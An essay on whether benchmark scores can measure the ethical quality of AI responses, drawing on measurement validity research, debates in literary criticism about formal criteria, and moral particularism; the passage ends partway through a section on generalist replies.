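# Whether Benchmark Metrics Can Capture the Ethical Quality of AI Responses

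## What a benchmark measures and what ethical quality includes

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a rule for scoring a system's responses to them. "Metric" means either that rule or the number it yields. Land surveyors first used the word "benchmark" for a groove in a surface from which they measured heights, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues. Developers now use benchmarks to compare systems and track their progress, and the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in judging which systems are risky.

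Many benchmarks test skills such as arithmetic or programming. A growing number test whether a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, responds well to questions about right and wrong. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, identifies 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and the count was doubling about every 14 months.

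These papers concern the ethical quality of a response, which is how good it is by moral standards. This covers what the response recommends, what it notices, how it treats the person, and what it leads to. Researchers disagree about whether a number can capture that. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody could build a benchmark for whether a system "is" ethical, and that it makes more sense to ask which values a system follows and whose they are. Snoswell and colleagues think that most current tests measure the wrong things and that better ones are possible. The disagreement is partly about ethics and partly about measurement, and understanding the measurement part requires knowing how a score is produced.

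### From a quality to a number

Users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, as Kearns points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and a score on a mathematics benchmark is only evidence about that. Measuring a quality with a benchmark requires six decisions: what the quality is, which cases to use, what to observe in the responses, how to score those observations, how to combine the scores, and how to interpret the result.

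Whether a text demeans a social group is already partly a moral question. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) work out how to measure the amount of such text in a system's output. People mean many things by "demeaning", and Wallach and colleagues call this loose range of meanings the background concept. They narrow it to a "systematized concept", a definition explicit enough to connect the word with something observable. Their example covers particular groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. People can object to these choices before anyone has scored anything. Someone with a disability might say that the patterns should also include calling disabled people "inspirational".

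In practice, many builders skip this stage and go straight from naming a concept to writing a test for it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks whose builders never settled whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgements had to decide for themselves. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Builders defined what they were measuring in 78% of the articles, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness".

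A benchmark's cases are a sample from a much larger population of situations, and its score generalizes to that population only if the sample resembles it. About 12% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied entirely on whatever dataset was at hand, and another 27% relied on one in part. They give the example of exams that forbid calculators, which use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on those problems does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Moral benchmarks have a similar weakness. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 54% of the papers used artificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five), while 20% used cases from real life.

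The builder then has to decide what to look at. Wallach and colleagues would count how often each language pattern appears in an output. The builder of a moral benchmark could record only which of two options a model picks, or could have someone read several paragraphs of advice the model wrote. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but developers can game them and they rarely resemble real use. Free text is more realistic but costs more to evaluate.

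For the scoring itself, four methods recur in work on moral responses:

- An answer key is a list of verdicts that the benchmark counts as correct, a verdict being the conclusion a response reaches about what is right or what to do. ETHICS, a collection of short moral cases, works this way.
- Human ratings come from people who read a response and say how good it is, or which of two responses they prefer.
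- A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, specific to one case, that a response meets or fails one by one, as in the expert-written lists of Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*.
- A model judge is a language model that grades the responses of a language model.

The methods overlap, since a model judge can apply a rubric. Matching against a fixed answer is the most common method across benchmarks of every kind. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it, while 17% used model judges and 13% used human ratings.

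Wallach and colleagues add up their counts, first across patterns and then, if they want a figure for the whole system, across outputs. This treats one comparison to an animal as exactly as demeaning as one comparison to an inanimate object. Anyone who adds up scores on moral criteria makes a similar assumption about how much each criterion matters.

The interpretation of results often gets little attention. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for people who run AI evaluations, excludes both interpreting results and building evaluations from its scope. NIST, the US standards agency, concedes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Benchmark builders do not always provide the evidence needed to interpret results. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty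 estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that they measure what they claim to measure.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scorings of the same response agree. If one rater gives a piece of advice a 2 and another gives it a 9, a reader can't learn much from either score. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe a personality trait directly and have to argue from indirect evidence that a test measures it. A measure needs high reliability to have high validity, but high reliability is not enough, because a measure can consistently measure the wrong thing.

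In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to gauge how much weight a person puts on care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity. They assessed the reliability of the whole test by checking whether a model answered consistently when the same item came in a slightly different form. They reworded the items and compared the models' consistency with that of 150 people who answered both versions. The models stayed within the human range on this questionnaire. Changing the punctuation mark at the end of the prompt made little difference to most of them.

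Jung and colleagues then asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which values the advice affirmed. If the questionnaire were valid in the sense that matters to users, a model that scored high on a value would tend to favour that value in its advice. The rank correlations between the scores and the advice were weakly positive or negative, so the scores, though fairly steady, were almost no use for predicting what the models would advise.

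Many models changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so the steadiness had a limit. GPT-4o's judgements also contain errors, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, the study is useful because it shows that a measure can pass one standard check on validity and fail another. The questionnaire had convergent validity, which means that it agreed with measures of related things. The models' scores for authority rose with their scores for benevolent sexism, as they do in people. But the questionnaire lacked ecological validity, which is agreement with behaviour in realistic settings.

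Benchmarks can also lack discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not simply track something else. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 110 critiques of benchmarks, cite a 2024 study in which Ren and colleagues found that many well-known safety benchmarks, including ETHICS, correlate highly with general capability. A developer could then claim that a model is safer when it is merely more capable.

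### Five things "ethical quality" can mean

The difficulty with ethical quality starts at the first of the six decisions, because the phrase covers at least five different things. An invented case and two invented replies help to tell them apart.

A woman asks an AI system whether she should tell her dying father that the family has sold his house.

Reply A is long. It lists everyone with a stake in the matter: the father, the daughter, the other relatives, and the staff who look after him. It goes through the considerations, including honesty, the father's right to know about his own affairs, the distress the news could cause, how much he can still understand, the chance that he hears it from someone else, and how the daughter may feel later if she keeps silent. Then it suggests next steps, such as talking to the care staff and agreeing with the relatives on what to say.

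Reply B is four sentences long and asks her what her father's questions have been about. If he keeps asking when he can go home, the reply says, she is already giving him some answer every time, and she needs to work out what she can honestly say. If his questions are about other things, he may not need to hear about the house from her now. Reply B leaves out the relatives, the care staff, and the chance that he hears the news from someone else.

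One meaning of "ethical quality" is the quality of the verdict. Neither reply here gives a plain yes or no, though a reader could see a leaning in either. Researchers have mostly tested verdicts. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 68 did so, and 75% compared the model's judgements with a reference answer.

Ethical quality can also mean which facts and reasons a response picks out as morally relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses this separately from the verdict. In that study, language models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard published vignettes, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Kilov's group, MINT Lab. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than the humans. Whoever wrote the standard vignettes had apparently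 already picked out many of the relevant facts. In the daughter's case, reply A names far more considerations than reply B. But reply B depends on a fact that she has not supplied, and only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether a model can tell when it needs to know more before it judges.

A reply's manner towards the person is separate from its content. Two replies can give the same advice, one patiently and the other briskly or condescendingly. Calling a disabled person "inspirational" is a fault of manner, since the content looks like praise. The daughter might find reply A careful, or feel that someone has handed her a form to fill in. She might find reply B attentive, or feel that she asked for help and got a question back.

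Ethical quality also includes the grounds for a response, meaning the considerations that actually produced it, which may differ from the reasons written in it. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. It was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes with which doctors treat the condition, and its performance fell by over 20% once the researchers removed the images with drains. A system could likewise produce sound moral advice because similar words often follow similar questions. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities raise this concern in a paper in *Nature*. As UAB (the University of Alabama at Birmingham) reports, they hold that current tests do not prove moral competence, which is the ability to produce acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them acceptable.

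The fifth thing is the effect on the people concerned, which lies outside the text. It includes what the daughter says to her father that evening, how he takes it, and how she remembers it. Their conversation can go badly after a thoughtful reply or well after a clumsy one. Benchmarks seldom come close to measuring this. In 66 of the 69 papers, the researchers used static cases in which no real person received the reply, and Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% of language-model benchmarks in general.

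Suppose someone scores replies A and B using an answer key, human ratings, a rubric or a model judge, and one scores higher. Which of the five could the difference in score reflect: the verdict, the considerations noticed, the manner towards the daughter, the system's grounds for its answer, or the effect on her and her father?

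## Formal criteria in literary judgement and the objections to them

Literary critics have argued for centuries about whether anyone can judge a text by standards fixed before reading it. They found that the same feature can improve one text and spoil another, a problem that also comes up with replies A and B.

Critics use "formalism" for two separate claims. The form-only claim is that a work's value lies in its form, the way its parts fit together, and not in its moral content. The general-criteria claim is that critics can judge a work's value by formal criteria, which are general standards stated in advance that someone can check against the text itself. A formal criterion can be about moral content. For example, "The reply mentions the father's right to know about his own affairs" is a formal criterion, and reply A meets it.

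A person can believe that only form matters in a work of art without believing that there are general criteria for judging it, or the reverse. The art critic Clive Bell held that only "relations and combinations of lines and colours" matter in a painting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), but he relied on a feeling to tell him which combinations were good. Someone who thinks that honesty about suffering makes every novel better accepts a general criterion but rejects the claim that only form matters.

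The claim that literature can be judged by general criteria had enthusiastic supporters in the early eighteenth century. Theorists known as *les géomètres* wanted to make literary criticism as rigorous as Descartes had made physics, and one of them, Terrasson, recommended mathematics as the best preparation for a critic. Jean-Baptiste Dubos disagreed in 1719, writing that people judge a stew by tasting it, not by working out the proportions of its ingredients. The philosopher David Hume accepted that a reader often has to reason hard to understand a poem, but he thought the judgement of its beauty was a feeling that came afterwards. He still believed that taste follows general principles, which people could discover by observation. So principles of good writing might exist even if critics don't reach their judgements by applying them.

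### Judging the text alone

The New Critics, named after a 1941 book by John Crowe Ransom, dominated American literary criticism in the mid-twentieth century. They practised close reading, working through a text in detail to see how its words and images fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics*, they gave little or no weight to a work's origins, its effects on individual readers, or its influence on society. The poet and critic Allen Tate put it this way: "We must return to, we must never leave, the poem itself."

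Two essays by the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley defend this practice. "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) argues that a poet's intention is not a standard for judging the poem. The critic needs no other evidence if the poet succeeded, because the intention is visible in the poem. If the poet failed, letters and diaries are evidence only of what the poet meant to write.

In "The Affective Fallacy" (1949), Wimsatt and Beardsley argued that readers' reports of tears or shivers vary too widely for a critic to learn much about a poem from them. They thought a reader who explains the feeling precisely will end up describing the parts of the poem that caused it, so the critic may as well start with those.

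A critic who follows both essays ignores the author's intention and the reader's feelings. This leaves out two of the five things that "ethical quality" can mean, because intention corresponds roughly to the grounds of a response and the reader's feelings are part of its effect. Ignoring any one reader's feelings is reasonable when judging a poem that thousands of people will read over several centuries, but harder to justify when judging advice to one woman about a conversation with her father.

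Beardsley also proposed standards for judging the text. In *Aesthetics* (1958), he collected the reasons that critics give when they praise or criticise works. He set aside reasons about the author, such as sincerity, and reasons about the effect on an audience, and he treated moral value as a separate matter. He argued that the remaining reasons all come down to three general canons:

- Unity is how well the work holds together. A critic appeals to it by calling a work well organised.
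- Complexity is how much the work contains and how varied its parts are, as when a critic calls it rich in contrasts.
- Intensity is the strength of qualities that belong to the work as a whole, such as tenderness, irony or tragic feeling.

Beardsley's canons are the closest thing in criticism to a rubric, although he attached no weights to them. They let a critic break down an overall judgement and find the source of a disagreement. Two critics may rate a long novel differently, for example, because one thinks it badly organised and the other admires its range.

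Beardsley chose these three criteria because he thought a good work can give people an aesthetic experience, and that such an experience is itself unified, complex and intense. In his later essay *Aesthetic Experience*, he still believed in aesthetic experience but conceded that it accounts for only a limited part of people's aesthetic life.

The canons also conflict with each other. A limerick is more unified than most long novels but much less complex, and there is no rule in the canons for how much of one quality makes up for a lack of the other. Francis Hutcheson's eighteenth-century claim that "unity in variety" reliably gives aesthetic pleasure had the same problem. The encyclopedia article *Aesthetics, Problems of* points out that it is hard to say whether a thing has the right degree of unity or variety.

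Even a critic with good criteria may need to know things that are not in the work. The philosopher Kendall Walton imagined a kind of artwork called a "guernica", which has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but a surface moulded like a relief map. People who saw Picasso's flat picture as a guernica might find it cold and lifeless, whereas people who see it as a painting find it violent and dynamic. Viewers can't settle who is right by looking harder at the canvas, because they have to know that Picasso intended a painting and that his society had an established practice of making them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Judging a work's intensity likewise depends on knowing what kind of work it is.

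### Objections to general criteria

The English critic F. R. Leavis published *Revaluation*, a reassessment of English poetry, in 1936. The literary historian René Wellek responded by asking him to state his assumptions more explicitly and defend them systematically. Leavis quoted the request in his reply, *Literary Criticism and Philosophy* (1937, reprinted 1997), and admitted that he had not defended his assumptions or even stated them.

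Wellek had also drafted the standard he thought Leavis was using. A 2017 blog post on *Literary Criticism and Philosophy* reproduces part of it. Under this standard, poetry must have a serious relation to actuality and a firm grip on it, and must not be cut off from ordinary living. It should show spiritual health and should not indulge in private fantasy or in emotion for its own sake. With a little editing, these requirements could become a rubric with five or six items.

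Leavis objected to Wellek's idea that he measured each poem against a standard, not to the accuracy of the items Wellek listed. In his account, a critic who reads a poem fully is already valuing it. The critic then places it by comparing it with other poems, and over the years develops a sense of how particular poems stand to one another. He thought that phrases such as "a firm grip on the actual" had very little meaning apart from the poems he had used them about, and that the way to defend them was to return to those poems and ask whether the reader found the same thing.

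This is a fair description of how an experienced reader works, but it doesn't fully answer Wellek. A reader who looks again and still disagrees with Leavis has no way to find out why. Someone who thinks "spiritual health" is a bad standard for poetry can object to it only once somebody has written it down. For much the same reason, Wallach and colleagues want builders of AI benchmarks to define concepts like "demeaning" explicitly.

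The philosopher Arnold Isenberg made a more precise objection in "Critical Communication" (1949). Suppose a critic praises a painting and gives as a reason the wavelike contour that a group of figures forms in the foreground. The critic seems to be arguing like this:

1. Any painting with a wavelike contour is better for having it.
2. This painting has a wavelike contour.
3. Therefore, this painting is better for having it.

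But nobody believes the first step. Plenty of bad paintings have wavelike contours, and the contour might be the flaw in some of them. Isenberg thought the same was true of any purely descriptive feature a critic might mention.

He concluded that critics' reasons are directions for perceiving the work. A critic who mentions the contour is telling the viewer where to look and how to group the figures, and if this succeeds, the viewer sees what the critic saw. If the viewer finds the contour and still sees nothing good in the painting, the reason has failed, even though the critic described the contour accurately.

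Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) separates two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel has many characters. Saying that the painting is delicate, or that the characters never come to life, takes what he called taste, by which he meant an ability to notice things, not a personal preference. Sibley accepted that a vase is delicate because of features such as its colour and curve, but he argued that no list of such features guarantees that it is delicate.

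He compared "delicate" with "intelligent". Neither word has a fixed definition, but being good at chess can only count towards intelligence, and once we know enough facts like that about someone, we can't sensibly deny that they are intelligent. Pale colour, slimness and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but they are equally typical of insipid ones, so however fully a vase is described in these terms, we still have to look at it to find out whether it is delicate.

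The same feature can have opposite effects in different works. Regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Sibley added that a critic might say that a certain pale colour keeps one picture from being delicate, and then cite the same colour as the reason another picture is delicate.

Sibley thought that a description can rule out some aesthetic terms. A picture of only very pale blue and grey bars on a pale background can't be garish, and someone who hears that description doesn't need to see the picture to know this. Rules can therefore exclude some judgements even if they can't establish others.

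Sibley also described a man who lacks taste and hides it by working out rules from what other people say. The man often gives the right answer, but, as with the X-ray model that relied on chest drains, a small change in an object could ruin his calculations at any time without his knowing. In Sibley's view, he has guessed that things are delicate without seeing that they are.

Sibley's argument is also a problem for Beardsley's canons, because "unified" is the first word on Sibley's list of terms that require taste. A critic can't check a poem for unity the way one checks it for rhyme. Two critics could agree on the canon of unity and still disagree about whether a poem meets it.

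It is less clear how far the argument applies to moral judgement. Sibley suggested that "discourteous" works like "intelligent", so he may have thought that enough facts about how someone behaved could settle whether they were rude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, says that moral concepts arguably resemble aesthetic ones, in that people give reasons for applying them even though no conditions govern their use. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether rules can capture moral judgement.

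### Replies in defence of general criteria

Beardsley answered the objection about exceptions in "On the Generality of Critical Reasons" (1962). He agreed that a touch of humour might help one tragedy and hurt another, but he thought humour matters only through its effect on unity, complexity or intensity. In his view, an increase in any of those three always improves a work if the other two do not suffer. The canons therefore have no exceptions on this account, and Isenberg's counterexamples show only that descriptive features count differently in different works.

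This makes the canons hard to refute but also hard to use. A writer who adds a subplot to make a play more complex will usually change its unity too, so the condition that no other quality suffers is rarely met. A critic still needs taste to tell whether the play has become less unified.

Sibley defended a looser kind of general criterion. In *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (collected in 2001), he distinguished neutral descriptions, aesthetic judgements such as "delicate", and overall judgements of merit. His argument about "delicate" concerns the step from neutral descriptions to aesthetic judgements. In a later essay, "General Reasons and Criteria in Aesthetics", he thought that generalisations were possible about the step from aesthetic judgements to overall merit.

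Sibley's example is comedy. "It's good because it's comic" makes sense without further explanation, whereas "It's good because it lasts twelve minutes" would make a listener ask what was so good about twelve minutes. Sibley concluded that being comic is inherently positive, as are grace, balance and dramatic intensity, and that these qualities are general criteria of merit. But context can turn such a quality into a defect, as when a scene's being comic weakens a particular play. Sibley said that no mechanical procedure can determine when this has happened.

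A critic who accepts this has a list of qualities to look for and a reason for each. The list can't produce a score by itself, because someone has to decide whether each quality is present and whether it helps that particular work.

Other philosophers have tried to repair the first step of the argument that Isenberg rejected. Stephen Davies limits the principle to a type of work, so that a feature might improve every Italian Renaissance painting or every Hollywood western without improving art in general. This leaves fewer exceptions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies gives no good reason to think that it leaves none. John Bender weakens the principle to the claim that works with the feature tend to be better for it, which a single exception can't refute. But a critic who relied on tendencies could only say that a work was probably good, and people can say that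 without having seen the work.

Judging by principles raises a further problem, because a critic has to learn the principles somehow, most likely by noticing that good works tend to share certain features. That requires the critic to recognise good works without the principles. A principle therefore seems no more trustworthy than the judgements it came from, so it's unclear why anyone would use it instead of them.

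This argument is weaker than it looks, because a principle drawn from hundreds of careful judgements could be more trustworthy than one hurried judgement by a tired critic, just as an average of many measurements is usually better than one. The argument does show that the careful judgements have to come first. If critics have consistently overrated solemn novels, a principle drawn from their judgements will have the same bias.

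Isenberg's account doesn't easily explain why critics point to a work's features in support of what they say, if they simply perceive that the work is good and infer nothing. Dorsch (2013), in *Non-Inferentialism about Justification*, argues that views of this kind can't accommodate the practice, and can at best say that the features support the judgement without being evidence for it. Isenberg would have accepted that, since he thought a critic's reasons were directions for looking. But such directions are of little use when critics argue with people who have looked carefully and seen the same features.

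### Separating form from moral content

The objections so far apply to the general-criteria claim. An important argument against the form-only claim comes from the New Critic Cleanth Brooks, who attacked what he called "the heresy of paraphrase" in *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947). A reader can report that Robert Herrick's poem "Corinna's Going A-Maying" tells people to enjoy life while they can, but this summary leaves out the poem's particular attitude to that advice. Brooks observed that anyone who tries to correct such a summary has to keep adding qualifications and soon begins to use metaphors, so an adequate paraphrase would start turning into another poem.

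Brooks wanted critics to attend to the whole poem. His argument also makes it hard to say that a poem's value lies in its form and not in its content, since he denies that anyone can examine the content separately.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied this thought to ethics in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She argued that a writer's style conveys a view of what matters. A treatise in flat, general prose implies that the important things about a situation are general and that a detached reader can grasp them. A novel by Henry James, with its long attention to one person's perceptions of another, implies that some important things are particular and that noticing them takes feeling.

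Nussbaum's main example comes from James's *The Golden Bowl*. Adam Verver has to let go of his married daughter Maggie, and he does so partly by coming to see her as a creature floating and shining in a warm sea. Nussbaum considers replacing this image with a plain statement, such as that Adam recognised his daughter as an independent adult. The statement is true, but it leaves out the generosity with which he sees her, which Nussbaum thinks is the moral achievement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* quotes her description of moral knowledge as "seeing a complex, concrete reality in a highly lucid and richly responsive way".

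Nussbaum chose a small group of novels that suit her argument, and she says she isn't making claims about literature in general. But the example shows that two descriptions can report the same decision for the same reason and still differ in moral quality.

Wayne Booth's *The Company We Keep* (1988) asks how anyone can judge the ethical quality of fiction. It starts with an incident at the University of Chicago in the 1960s. Paul Moses, a Black colleague of Booth's, refused to go on teaching *Huckleberry Finn* because he found its portrayal of Black people offensive and thought it harmful to students. Booth and his other colleagues were sure at the time that Moses was misreading a great novel. Booth later decided that Moses had raised a serious question they had brushed aside.

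Booth compares reading a book to spending time with a friend, and asks whether the friend is good company. He coined the word "coduction" for how readers reach an answer. A reader compares the book with other books and experiences, hears what other readers made of it, and revises the first impression. Booth lists questions to ask about a book's company, such as how intimate it is and how far its world is from the reader's own, but he has no formula for adding up the answers. His method resembles the one Leavis defended, with more emphasis on readers who disagree.

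Booth's method can change a judge's mind, as it changed his own about *Huckleberry Finn*. A list of criteria written by his colleagues in the 1960s would probably have preserved their mistake. But the change took him many years, and the method depends on the right people being in the conversation.

Richard Posner, a US judge and legal scholar, attacked both Nussbaum and Booth in "Against Ethical Criticism" (1997). Posner defends autonomism, the view that aesthetic value is independent of moral value, and the survey *Rethinking autonomism* treats his version as the radical one. He makes three main objections to ethical criticism:

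- Moral content is irrelevant to whether a work is good as literature.
- Novels are no better a source of moral knowledge than history, science or dealings with real people.
- Reading great literature doesn't make people good. Some Nazis loved literature, and professors of English behave no better than anyone else.

The objection about Nazis is a good one against anyone who thinks that fine novels reliably improve their readers. Nussbaum and Booth claim only that a good novel engages a reader's mind in a good way during the reading, and that this can help people who already have some concern for others. A judgement about the attitudes in a book also doesn't depend on what the book causes, since a novel can be racist even if nobody has read it.

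Posner is less convincing when he argues that moral content is irrelevant, partly because he doesn't maintain this position consistently. He writes that literature helps people make sense of their lives, and Nussbaum replies that this is what she has been saying all along. He also defends his own outlook by saying that it promotes openness and tolerance, which are moral values.

The philosophers Noël Carroll and Berys Gaut take a position between Posner's and that of older moralists such as Tolstoy, who judged art by its moral purpose. Carroll's "moderate moralism" is the view that a moral defect in a work is sometimes also an aesthetic defect. He points out that readers use their own moral understanding to fill gaps in a story, such as whom to pity. If a story is meant to produce a response that morally sensitive people can't have, it fails as a story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy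 illustrates this with *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's film in praise of Hitler. Viewers may admire the camera work, but morally sensitive viewers can't see Hitler as the glorious leader the film portrays. The film's central moral fault therefore also prevents it from affecting them as intended.

James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean object that the immoral perspective isn't enough to make a work morally or aesthetically defective. Each conclusion needs a further premise, and the two premises differ. Carroll answers that he needs only a reason that is central to both explanations, and this seems right. A brittle steel beam can be the central reason a bridge was both dangerous and expensive to repair, even though each result also had other causes.

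Gaut's "ethicism" is a stronger view. A work that shows an attitude calls for a certain response from its audience, such as finding cruelty funny. If that response is unethical, the audience has a reason not to give it. Gaut counts this as an aesthetic failure of the work, because the responses a work calls for matter aesthetically. Every moral flaw of this kind makes a work worse to some extent, though the work may still be great for its other merits.

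Carroll's counterexample is an immoral joke. A cruel joke can be well made and funny, so being amused by it may be morally wrong without being a mistake about the joke. Gaut could reply that an unethical response is never fully merited, but Carroll says this would assume what Gaut set out to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in Gaut's defence that ideally moral people might not laugh at all, but that seems to change the subject from whether the joke is funny to who is willing to enjoy it.

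Gaut rejects the form-only claim but accepts general criteria. He thinks that moral content affects a work's value according to principles. *Art, Emotion and Ethics*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes these principles as having "invariant valence but disparate strength", meaning that a moral flaw always counts against a work, but may count a lot in one work and very little in another. The review contrasts his view with an "anti-theoretical" view, on which a work's moral dubiousness can sometimes be one of its merits. People who hold that view also reject the form-only claim, but they have no general principle to put in a rubric.

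### What a scoring rule assumes

Anyone who uses a scoring rule for AI responses must accept the general-criteria claim, but not the form-only claim. Posner and his critics disagree largely about how broadly to define "aesthetic", and a person scoring replies A and B doesn't need to settle that question. The score is supposed to measure ethical quality, so the rule can reward moral content directly.

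Suppose the rule gives a point to any reply that names everyone with a stake in the decision, so reply A gets the point and reply B doesn't. Whoever wrote the rule decided, before seeing either reply, that naming these people makes a reply better. Isenberg thought no critic would accept this kind of principle, and this one has the usual exceptions. A hospital that wanted a policy on giving bad news to confused patients would find the list in reply A useful, but the same list may make the daughter feel like a case to be processed.

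Criteria written for a single case, such as those in MoReBench, avoid some of these exceptions as Davies tried to, by covering a narrower range. They don't avoid all of them, because two replies to the same question can be good in different ways. A sentence about the care staff might improve reply B or distract the daughter from what her father has been asking. Someone writing a rubric can't know which without seeing the reply.

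The rule could reward something less specific, such as "shows attention to the daughter's situation". This is closer to Sibley's general criteria, and it's much harder to think of a case where attention would be a fault. But the rule doesn't help the grader decide whether reply B's question to her is attentive or evasive. Rules are better at excluding replies. A grader could know from a description that a reply mocking the dying father wasn't kind, just as Sibley could know that the pale picture wasn't garish.

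The commitment is weakest when a person reads both replies and says which is better, since they may have no criteria in mind beforehand. It is strongest when the rule lists the considerations a reply should contain and ignores how they are expressed. Such a rule also assumes that a summary preserves what is morally important in a reply, which Brooks and Nussbaum deny. "Considers honesty" fairly summarizes both an item in reply A's list and the remark in reply B that the daughter already gives her father some answer every time he asks to go home, so both replies would get the same point.

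## Whether moral judgement can be put into rules

Moral philosophers, like critics, disagree about general criteria. Generalists think we should understand morality in terms of principles, such as "keep your promises", and particularists deny this. Kant and the utilitarians belong to the generalist tradition. Particularists draw on Aristotle, who thought generalisations about conduct hold only "for the most part".

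The particularist claim that matters most for benchmarks is that no finite set of rules yields the right moral judgement in every case (uncodifiability). If this is true, any list of general rules for judging replies will misjudge some replies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes two roles for principles. A standard explains why acts are right or wrong, and a guide helps people decide what to do. For an investor, "buy low and sell high" is a standard and "have a diversified portfolio" is a guide. A scoring rule has to do less than either, because it only has to rank responses correctly. It could do this well without explaining why one response is better than another.

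### McDowell's argument for uncodifiability

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts with kindness, which he treats as a sort of knowledge because a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. Noticing people's feelings is not enough, since a kind person must also be able to tell when the important fact is that one person has a right to something, not that another will be upset. McDowell concludes that the virtues are all aspects of a single ability to see what a situation requires.

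Even if this is knowledge, McDowell thinks there is no statement of it that someone could combine with the facts of a case to deduce what to do. However carefully a person wrote down her moral outlook as rules, applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong in some cases. This could happen even if she hadn't changed her mind since writing them, because the rules never captured what she thought.

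McDowell's example is a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her knowledge that this friend needs comfort explain what she did. But if she had also promised the host that she would come, the explanation would have to cover why she acted on her concern for her friend and not on her promise. A ranking of concerns would do this, but McDowell denies that anyone can draw one up in advance for every predicament. In his view, she stays with her friend because her friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters. She notices this because she is someone who "sees situations in a certain distinctive way", not because she applies universal principles.

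McDowell thinks it should be clear to "an unprejudiced eye" that every moral code has exceptions, and he doesn't try to prove it. He spends more effort on the prejudice that he thinks hides this, the idea that people can judge consistently only if a rule guides them. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, a man follows the instruction "Add 2" correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and can't see that he has made a mistake. Nothing in his earlier answers ruled this out. We expect 1002 because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, and McDowell thinks moral judgement depends on a shared sense of the same kind.

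The example may show that people can judge consistently without a rule they could state. It doesn't show that moral rules have exceptions, because it applies equally to arithmetic, and a machine can mark sums correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar concern about such arguments, noting that Kant's followers "could sleep easily" if his basic principle turned out to have the same standing as an elementary rule of logic. The case that moral judgement can't be put into rules therefore depends on the exceptions, and it would be stronger with an explanation of why they keep appearing.

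### Dancy's holism of reasons

Jonathan Dancy's explanation is that reasons are holistic, meaning that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but on other occasions it may be a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way.

Dancy names four ways in which context affects whether a feature is a reason, or how strong a reason it is. A defeater stops a feature from being a reason. If a funny remark is also offensive, its humour may give the speaker no reason at all to make it, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs. An enabler is a condition that lets the feature be a reason, such as an audience that will enjoy the joke. An intensifier strengthens a reason, as when the mood is too sombre and people need to laugh, and an attenuator weakens one.

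The daughter deciding what to tell her dying father could face the same kind of reversal. His authority over his own affairs seems to be a reason to tell him that the family has sold his house. But if he had asked his children a year ago to stop telling him about money, that same authority would be a reason not to mention the sale.

Dancy defines particularism as the view that moral thought and judgement are possible without a suitable supply of principles. Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's 2004 book of that name, objects that this is too easy to accept, since many things are possible that people do badly or rarely. The interesting question is whether people can judge well without principles, or whether they normally do.

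### The generalists' replies

W. D. Ross had already proposed a compromise in 1930. He listed kinds of conduct, such as acts of gratitude, that are always obligatory in a sense. He called these prima facie duties, and each holds other things being equal. These duties can conflict, as when someone has to break a promise to meet for lunch to help the victim of a car accident. Ross thought the promise still counts in such a case, even though helping matters more. He saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what a person should do overall.

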